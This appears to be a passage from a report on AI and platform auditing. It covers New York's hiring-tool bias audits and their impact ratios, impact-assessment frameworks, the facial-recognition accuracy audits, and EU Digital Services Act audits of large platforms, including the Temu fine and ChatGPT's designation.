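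Suppose one employer sets a cut-off score on the CV product, and only applicants above it advance. Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 300 advance (30%). Of 1,000 in group B, 210 advance (21%). The impact ratio for group B is

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

The ratio of 0.70 is below the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal guidelines that generally treats a ratio under 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would have needed 240 successful applicants to reach 0.80. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the product, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

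If a tool only scores applicants, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 520 people in group A and 480 in group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If recruiters interview only the 200 highest scorers, 130 from group A and 70 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the law's measures for not reflecting how employers use the tools, since employers often set their own cut-offs.

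### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not account for qualifications. Suppose 500 applicants in group A and 350 in group B are qualified, and the product advances 60% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. It again advances 300 people from group A and 210 from group B, so the ratio is 0.70, although qualified applicants from both groups had the same chance.

The ratio can also miss a disparity between qualified applicants. If group B had 750 qualified applicants and 300 of them advanced, the ratio would be 1.00, but qualified people in group B would have had a 40% chance of advancing, compared with 60% in group A. An auditor who wants to compare qualified applicants needs a measure of qualification that is not itself biased. Using years of continuous employment, for example, would build the penalty for career breaks into the audit.

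Ratios from small groups are unreliable. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the true ratio could be just above 0.80. With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from about 0.43 to 1.14, so the data would be compatible with no disadvantage.

In one of the city's worked examples, seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advance, giving a ratio of 0.789. If one more woman had advanced, the ratio would have been about 0.90. This group makes up less than 2% of the data, so auditors may leave out its ratio if they justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate. This avoids a misleading figure, but audits may never report a ratio for a group that is small at every employer.

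Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the calculation leaves them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change the ratio by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to one group. Suppose the employer also had 200 such applicants, all in group B. If none of them advanced, group B's selection rate would be 210 ÷ 1,200, or 17.5%. If all of them advanced, it would be 410 ÷ 1,200, or about 34.2%. With group A's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.14.

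Pooled data can hide a disparity at one employer. The city allows several employers to share an audit if each contributes its own data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data. If ten employers each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, nine might advance 30 from each group while the tenth advances 30 from group A but only 12 from group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.40 at the tenth employer but 0.94 in the pooled data, and all ten could publish the pooled figure.

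The ratio also covers only the stage where the employer uses the tool. If recruiters then hire 30 people from each group, the groups end up equal. If they hire 30 from group A and 10 from group B, the final gap is much wider than the one at screening. The published ratio is 0.70 in both cases.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for evidence of compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

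These low numbers don't necessarily mean that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same CV product, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and outsiders can't see how they make their decisions.

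Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. The employer may have no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, may send notices by email instead of posting them, or may have put the documents somewhere hard to find. The other three explanations would involve a breach or a risk of one. The employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided to keep a completed audit private.

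The published figure therefore can't be converted into a compliance rate. The rate would be 5% if all 391 employers needed an audit, but 90% if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

There is still reason to suspect employers that don't publish an audit, because an employer that expects a bad result could find it cheaper not to publish. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one.

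Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues had analysed earlier, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.80. The two findings are compatible, because a full audit contains 23 ratios for sex, race and their combinations, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

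The evidence was poor. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for these applicants as described above, they found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check would have been below 0.80. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of data on real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few applicants. Some auditors generated the scores with a random-number function, so their results didn't measure how the tool treated anyone. In other cases, several employers posted identical figures for what seemed to be the same tool, and readers couldn't tell how much of the data came from each employer.

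### Enforcement and changes in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office.

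The city's staff noticed far fewer problems than the comptroller's staff did in the same material. This comparison is better evidence about the reviewers than about the rate of non-compliance among New York employers. The 17 problems do not give that rate, because the comptroller called them potential problems and one company may have had more than one. The sample of 32 companies also left out every employer that had not published an audit.

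The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Applicants may also not know that an employer used a tool. The low number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that employers complied.

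The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check bias audits more thoroughly and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

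The department has become more active under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who took charge in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. These changes help the department find violations, but they do not show that employers' audits have improved. A bill introduced in the city council in May would create a separate AI office with its own complaint portal.

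The federal government is withdrawing support for the standards that the city's calculation draws on. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The department argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which issued the guidelines with other agencies, planned to rescind parts of them. The law firm Ogletree reported a target date of November 2026 for the final rule, which had not been issued when the firm wrote.

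In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports from which New York takes its race and sex categories. The city defines the impact ratio in its own rule, so auditors could still calculate it, but the city might have to write its own list of categories. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that even without the guidelines, employers would remain liable for practices with unjustified unequal effects.

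Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches from New York. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants and employees from October 2027 but will not require bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

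### Procedures for impact assessments

A bias audit in New York normally uses past results, whereas an organisation can write an impact assessment before it uses a system. Several bodies have published procedures for writing impact assessments.

| Procedure | Intended users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Legal duty from December 2027 |
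| HUDERIA (2024) | Governments and companies | Voluntary guidance |
| Decision-tree toolkit (2026) | Very large online platforms and their auditors | Research proposal |

ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out the impact assessments required by ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The organisation decides when an assessment is necessary, who will do it and who must approve it. The assessors describe the system, its data, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and the likely benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. They record what the organisation will do about the harms and review the assessment when the system or its use changes. ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation can't be certified against it.

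The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is narrower but compulsory. An organisation covered by Article 27 must describe how it will use a high-risk system, how often and for how long, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It must then notify the national authority of the results. For uses such as hiring, the requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

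Most private employers will not have to do this assessment, even though the act classes hiring tools as high-risk. If the ten employers were in the EU, a public hospital among them would need one, but a clothing retailer would not. In similar cases, the hospital could rely on an assessment written by the vendor. This would save work, but the vendor's assessment might overlook how the hospital's own recruiters use the scores.

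HUDERIA is a four-part method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Assessors first study the system and its setting to decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. They identify and consult people whom the system may affect. They then judge how likely each harm is and how serious, widespread and reversible it would be. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and compensate people who suffer them. Consultation makes it more likely that someone will mention a problem such as career breaks, provided the organisation talks to people who have had one.

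The toolkit in *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), designed for the Digital Services Act, is the most detailed of the four on individual rights. It is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The assessor confirms that the act applies, describes the context, splits the platform into parts such as its recommendation system and its advertising, and asks whose rights each part could affect.

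The assessor next asks whether an interference with a right is also a violation. Removing a post interferes with the author's freedom of expression, but it violates that freedom only if the platform lacks a good enough justification. The assessor therefore records the reason for the interference and whether it is proportionate. To rate severity, the assessor considers how serious the breach is in itself, how the people affected see it, and its practical consequences, such as lost money or poorer well-being.

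The toolkit asks the assessor to look for situations that make someone vulnerable, rather than treating fixed groups as vulnerable. A carer returning to work might not usually count as vulnerable, but could become so if every job application had to pass through software that penalises career breaks.

Sekwenz and colleagues refined the toolkit in three workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 experts, who worked through the situations of two invented users. The workshops could show whether experts found the questions clear and where they disagreed, but not whether assessors who use the toolkit find more real harm than those who don't.

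### Assessments by users and measurements by outsiders

An employer that assesses its own use of the CV product can act before the product rejects anyone. It knows how recruiters will use the scores and can change how they plan to use them. But it has to predict the effects, and if it has already paid for the product, it has a reason to predict that they will be small.

Outsiders have less reason than the organisation to understate the effects they measure, though a campaign group may have reasons to exaggerate them. Outsiders usually begin work after the harm has begun, and they can study only what public access, volunteers or the law makes available. They may find a gap without being able to explain it.

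An auditor who has both the employer's assessment and the paired test results can use the assessment as a list of claims to test. If the employer wrote that career breaks would not affect scores, the results from the 500 pairs of CVs would contradict it, and the auditor should believe the measurement. If the employer wrote that recruiters read every CV whatever its score, the paired test could not check this, and the auditor would need to examine records or watch the recruiters at work.

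*Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known audit, shows that outsiders can test AI products without the companies' help. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each one by gender and skin type. The photographs were fairly uniform official portraits, so odd poses were unlikely to explain the products' errors.

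Microsoft's product was wrong about 6% of the time overall, but 21% of the time for darker-skinned women. None of the three products was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men. The audit measured the products' accuracy, not what happened to people when police or businesses used them.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the three products with the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

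| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all improved, and two of them had much lower error rates than Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had left out. This suggests that publicity had an effect, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates in the same way, so they may have improved too. The three named companies may also have improved more on these photographs than on others.

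In June 2020, during protests over police violence in the United States, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire features that infer gender. The audits had added to public criticism of the technology, but their own influence on these decisions is hard to establish. Some critics had never considered accuracy the main problem, because a product that recognises everyone equally well is also more useful for surveillance.

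## What the EU's audits of online platforms found about systemic risk

New York's bias audits measure a few effects of one hiring tool at a time. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors the much broader task of judging whether the largest online platforms and search engines properly assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The audited companies published 42 audit reports in the first two yearly cycles, and more began to appear in late 2026. These reports offer more evidence than any other set of audits about how auditors handle systemic risk.

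### How the audits work

Each provider does the first assessment itself. Article 34 of the DSA requires it to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of its service in the four areas listed in the act, at least once a year and again before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The provider must consider how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect the risks, and keep the supporting documents for regulators. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

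Suppose a video platform discovers that its recommendation system sometimes shows teenagers one dieting video after another. Under Article 34, the platform has to work out how often this happens and how much harm it does. Under Article 35, it has to reduce the risk, perhaps by limiting how many such videos a teenager sees in a row.

Under Article 37, the provider must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the provider meets these duties and many others, including those on complaints, advertising and reports about content moderation. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), an independent auditor must not have sold the provider other services in the previous 12 months, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result or serve the same provider for more than ten years in a row. The provider must give the auditor access to the data and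 premises needed for the audit.

For each duty, the auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, a negative opinion or a disclaimer. When an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific steps towards compliance. The provider then publishes the audit report, its own risk assessment and a response to the recommendations.

The European Commission set out the audit method in a separate delegated regulation, which requires reasonable assurance, a higher standard than limited assurance. The auditor must analyse whether the provider assessed its risks "diligently" and whether its measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. But most of the detailed provisions concern how the provider carried out its assessment. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, acknowledges that an auditor could read them as requiring only a check of procedure,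 although he thinks that reading is wrong.

### The first 19 audits

Nineteen platforms and search engines published audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms did 17 of the audits: EY did ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

John Albert of the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed what all 19 reports concluded about Articles 34 and 35 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* He found that most opinions were positive, with or without comments. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers, and only X received a negative opinion.

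Readers can learn little from the positive opinions about how large the risks were. According to Albert, auditors mostly checked whether the provider had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that broadly matched the act. An auditor of the video platform could confirm all of this without learning whether teenagers now see fewer dieting videos.

The auditors' comments were also mostly about procedure. KPMG, Deloitte and EY each advised a client (AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search respectively) to write clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of them said that a particular feature should have had one, since that would have meant deciding what counts as a "critical impact". This omission matters because a provider can badly misjudge whether a feature needs an assessment. TikTok had to withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards from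 the EU after launching it without a risk assessment.

Auditors were most comfortable assessing the duty to keep supporting documents, because they could ask to see the documents. Almost every provider received a positive opinion on this duty. FTI reached no conclusion about X, because it could not verify that X had produced or kept the documents.

### Why auditors checked procedures

The auditors had no agreed benchmark for a good assessment of systemic risks, such as those to civic debate. Zornetta argues that this made reasonable assurance practically impossible, especially since auditors had few precedents for giving it on such complex and qualitative matters. Most auditors used ISAE 3000, which contains no criteria for systemic risk. Some commentators had asked the Commission to accept limited assurance instead, but auditors would still have lacked those criteria.

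The delegated regulation leaves the auditor to define the criteria using information from the provider, including the provider's own benchmarks. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. In its Facebook report, EY therefore copied the text of the DSA as its criteria and added "management's definition" where Meta had one. For example, Meta defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which the user was blocked for 24 hours in the region concerned.

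Publishing these definitions let outsiders see and criticise them for the first time. But Holznagel found no passage in the Facebook report where EY explained that any of Meta's definitions was inadequate. He argues that an auditor who works this way is checking whether the provider follows its own reading of the law, whereas Article 37 requires the auditor to check whether it complies with the law itself.

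An auditor can miss a possible breach if it lacks a criterion to test against. Article 38, for example, requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram had such an option, but campaign groups complained that it did not stay switched on. EY, their auditor, reported no problem. If EY had first decided that users must have an effective choice, it would have had a reason to test how long the setting lasted.

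The audits left a larger gap in their treatment of algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithms because, it said, algorithms may not always work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation and confirmed that the main factors behind recommendations matched the public description. That helps users who want to know how the system works, but it does not show what the system recommends to particular users, such as teenagers with eating disorders.

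Holznagel thinks the auditors' stated worry was a reason to test the algorithms. The delegated regulation requires such tests only where an auditor is left with "reasonable doubts", but he argues that years of research, journalism and whistleblowers' evidence about recommendation systems should have raised those doubts. Auditors are also free to run the tests without such doubts.

If auditors interpreted the law for themselves, they would sometimes disagree. Holznagel sees this as an advantage, because competing interpretations could help regulators and companies settle what the law requires. Audit opinions would be less consistent in the meantime, but auditors could reduce the harm by publishing their criteria for readers to judge. FTI came closer to this than most auditors. To decide whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, it applied named readability tests and reported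 the standard it used.

### Disclaimers during investigations

The four disclaimers on systemic risk all concerned services that the Commission was already investigating. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the main duties in Articles 34 and 35. For TikTok, KPMG gave no conclusion on six. Both firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The guidance advised auditors in many cases not to give an opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the provider's compliance with it.

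The auditors argue that the Commission can demand documents they have never seen, some of which might contradict their conclusions. EY wrote that, for this reason, it had not been able to obtain enough evidence for an opinion. Albert suspects another motive, which is to avoid the legal or professional trouble an auditor could face if its opinion later clashed with a Commission decision.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. He also considers three defences that the auditors might have raised:

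- Confidentiality would allow a provider to black out parts of the published report, but not to leave a duty unaudited.
- A provider's refusal to cooperate could justify a gap, but EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully.
- Companies have only a limited right to avoid incriminating themselves, and the auditors did not rely on it.

Holznagel's case is stronger than the auditors'. An auditor's opinion covers only the evidence the auditor could obtain with proper work, and someone else might always hold contrary evidence. An auditor could state that an investigation was under way and still report what they found in the provider's files and systems. Holznagel reads the delegated regulation as making the opening of an investigation a reason for doubt, which should lead to more testing. But by the time of the 2025 reports, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the disclaimers,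 so auditors had little reason to stop issuing them.

### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risk. FTI, which does not belong to the European Contact Group, gave its opinions in 2024 despite the proceedings. It concluded that X had failed to properly examine what influenced its risks, as Article 34(2) requires, and to mitigate those risks, as Article 35(1) requires.

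FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but it did not provide the assessment. FTI also objected that X counted its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a way of reducing risk. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline content online but shows it to fewer people. FTI expected X to consider that leaving the content up could also increase risk.

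These findings concern X's procedures more than the harm people suffered, but they are more informative than those in most of the other reports because readers can see what FTI looked for and what was missing. FTI was not strict on everything. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

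X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The uncertainty was real for some findings, such as the one on "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". But it hardly explains why X could not write the missing assessment of data risks, since Article 34(2) explicitly names data practices.

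For the 2025 audit, X replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the coalition's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. The DSA allows a provider to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence. But FTI's negative opinions did not reappear in BDO's report, even though X had not acted on the related recommendations. Of the 19 services in the first cycle, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

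In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the rules on systemic risk, a question FTI had answered in 2024.

### Different tests for the same duty

Even when auditors tested algorithms, they tested different things. Solarova and colleagues compared the 2024 audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. They studied three duties that depend on how algorithms behave, concerning users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data. These duties are narrower than those in Articles 34 and 35, which the study did not cover.

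| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could find and change the settings | Could not confirm that the settings worked throughout the period |
| No profiling-based advertising to minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without a figure | Accepted the age that users state | No conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors |
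| No advertising based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

EY checked recommendation settings differently on Facebook and YouTube, so a setting that is easy to find but does nothing would pass the Facebook check and fail the YouTube one. Advertisers who can't select "diabetes" as a target may still reach people with diabetes by targeting an interest in blood-sugar monitors, and none of the three checks on sensitive data would rule that out.

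Solarova and colleagues observed that TikTok received less favorable conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar limits. A reader who ranked the platforms by their audit opinions could therefore reward the less candid auditor. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

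One proposed alternative is to test platforms with scripted accounts. To check advertising to minors, an auditor would create some accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and others with stated ages of 18 to 25, give both groups the same interests, and run them for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would then count how many advertisements matched each account's interests. This would measure what the platform does over time, which checking a settings page once can't do.

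Solarova and her co-authors propose to conclude that the platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults do. With too few accounts, chance could hide a real difference, and the auditor would wrongly accuse a platform that complies. A platform may also place an advertisement for running shoes next to a fitness video because of the video, without profiling the viewer. The auditor would need enough accounts to detect a difference of a stated size, and a way to distinguish advertisements matched to the video from those matched to the viewer.

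Earlier work cited by Solarova and colleagues found that audit firms also differed widely in how they drew samples and how much they disclosed about them, and that some relied heavily on data reported by the platforms. Platforms vary by country, language and time, so a sample can easily miss a local failure. Suppose 0.5% of user reports to a platform are in one small language, and the moderators who read that language are badly trained. A random sample of 300 reports would contain none in that language about 22% of the time, and otherwise usually only one or two. An auditor who wanted to rule out a failure rate of 5% in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with the usual 95% confidence, would need at least 59 reports in each, or 1,416 in total.

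The figures that platforms publish are not always reliable either. Zornetta studied the 19 auditors' findings on content moderation reports and found that about a third of the services did not fully comply with the basic reporting duty. For example, EY found that Facebook and Instagram had left out their restrictions on users' ability to earn money from posts. Few auditors systematically compared the reports with the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions, though doing so might have revealed more errors. Such errors can carry over into a platform's risk assessment if it uses its moderation figures to estimate how much illegal content people see.

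### What changed in 2025

The next round of reports came out in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services, four of them audited for the first time. Across all duties, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, but the results for systemic risk were less clear.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
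|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate them, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

With 23 services, 5% is one service and 18% is about four, so the number of services without a conclusion on these duties had hardly changed since 2024. KPMG found that most providers now had a general framework for assessing risk. Auditors mainly wanted better documentation, especially of how providers assess new features, and clearer links between each measure and a testable control.

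Auditors gave far more negative opinions on duties that are easier to check. The worst result was for Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people what it decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. On this duty, 43% of services received a negative opinion. An auditor can look up when the platform sent each message and what the message contained. Auditors had a much clearer standard for these messages than for systemic risk, so the table doesn't show that platforms handle systemic risk better.

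The fall in negative opinions does not prove that platforms improved. X's change of auditor removed several negative opinions from the totals. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, but its auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the act, and KPMG counted each as applying to every duty in the article. KPMG is one of the main DSA auditors, so it was partly assessing its own work.

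The totals for 2024 are uncertain. Zornetta's overall table lists 39 findings of non-compliance among roughly 1,300 conclusions, or 3%, while KPMG puts the share at 11% for the same reports. Two-thirds of the 39 concern Booking.com and X. The table lists none for Zalando, but her more detailed results include one, so the true share is probably higher than 3%.

The overall opinions are even less informative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. BDO gave X one because of the number of open investigations, although its opinions on X's individual duties were all positive or positive with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of open investigations.

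### The 2026 reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the reports available on 1 December, when some services had not yet published theirs. The biggest change concerned children. Most companies now compared their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors online that the Commission had published in July 2025. Snapchat's report, for example, added the risks that children under 13 would get onto its platform and that criminals would recruit children there.

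The guidelines give auditors a standard to measure companies against, and the audit of Pornhub suggests that an auditor can then challenge a company's reasoning as well as its paperwork. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. But FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, so its own approach may matter as much as the guidelines.

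Companies also treated generative AI as part of many risks instead of as a separate, emerging one. Google added risks from people using AI while thinking about suicide or self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok. X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly described them as content people make elsewhere and post on its platform. An auditor could test that claim by tracing a sample of the images to the tools that made them.

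Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether companies keep their users safe. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Without an estimate of how many it missed, readers can't tell whether TikTok labelled most AI-generated videos or a small fraction.

### What the Commission found at Temu

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese online marketplace Temu €200 million for a deficient risk assessment under the DSA. In the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), it listed three main faults in Temu's 2024 assessment:

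- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its recommendation system, and the influencers it pays to promote products, could spread those products further.

An auditor who read the assessment critically could have found its reliance on general information and its weak treatment of recommendations and influencers. Establishing the underestimate required examining the products. The Commission hired an independent testing organisation to buy goods on Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission also used data from customs and product-safety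 authorities.

The testers concentrated on certain kinds of product, so their results do not measure the share of illegal goods across Temu. But *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC had also found toys on Temu with up to 240 times the legal limit of chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

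According to KPMG, Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, 18 months after its designation under the DSA. Outsiders therefore could not compare the Commission's decision with the auditor's opinion on the same assessment.

Temu told Jahangir that the fine was disproportionate and that the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems. MLex's *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* reports that Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, and another Temu company have appealed. The Commission had given Temu until 28 August to submit a plan to correct the faults. Three other parts of the investigation, on addictive design, recommendations and researchers' access to data, were still open in May.

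The Commission has also acted against AliExpress. In June 2025 the company made binding commitments to address failures in risk management and other areas, which spared it a fine on those points. A separate inquiry into illegal products continued, and by December 2026 the Commission had fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

| Service | Auditor's opinion on Articles 34 and 35 | Commission's action |
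|---|---|---|
| X | Negative in 2024 (FTI); no conclusion on duties under investigation in 2025 (BDO) | Fined €120 million for transparency breaches, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | Disclaimer in 2024 (KPMG) | Binding commitments, June 2025; later fined €550 million over illegal products |
| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | Fined €200 million for its risk assessment, May 2026 |

Disclaimers make it hard to measure how often auditors are wrong. The Commission decides only on services it has investigated, and most auditors decline to give opinions on the duties under investigation. As a result, few positive opinions on systemic risk will ever be checked against a Commission decision on the same duty and period. Albert warns that this gap could last for years if auditors also decline to give opinions during appeals. Instead of waiting, auditors could buy and test a sample of products,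 as the Commission did with Temu.

### ChatGPT joins the regime

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. It described ChatGPT as a hybrid service that counts as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than Bing's 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

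OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks from ChatGPT and its algorithms, including risks to minors, mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Vermeulen's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* adds that OpenAI must include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable collection of the advertisements it shows.

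ChatGPT will also need a yearly audit. The Commission did not announce a date for the first one, but services designated in 2023 and 2024 were due to publish their first reports the following year, which suggests late 2027 for ChatGPT. Its auditor will have to decide early how to treat algorithms. If the auditor used EY's wording for YouTube, which gave no assurance on how algorithms are designed or operate, the opinion would not cover the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers.

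## Studies of risk that spreads across many organisations

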